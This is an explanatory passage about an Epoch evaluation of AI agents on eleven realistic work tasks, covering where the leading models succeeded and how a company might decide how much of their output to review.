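The tasks came from one organisation, but they resemble everyday work more closely than most benchmarks do. In the first round, in October, each model got about as much context as a new employee, one attempt at each of 11 tasks and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round, meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye. The leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to interpret results.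 A company with limited time for review might therefore spend more of it checking what a figure means and which records it covers than checking the arithmetic.

An agent that has done well on one type of task for some time may need less review on that task. Hong, Burnham and Bye dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. But people can see when a chart is bad, while they can't tell just by looking whether an average should be $50.00 or $56.25. Before relaxing its checks on averages, the company would need a record of cases in which someone had independently established the right answer.
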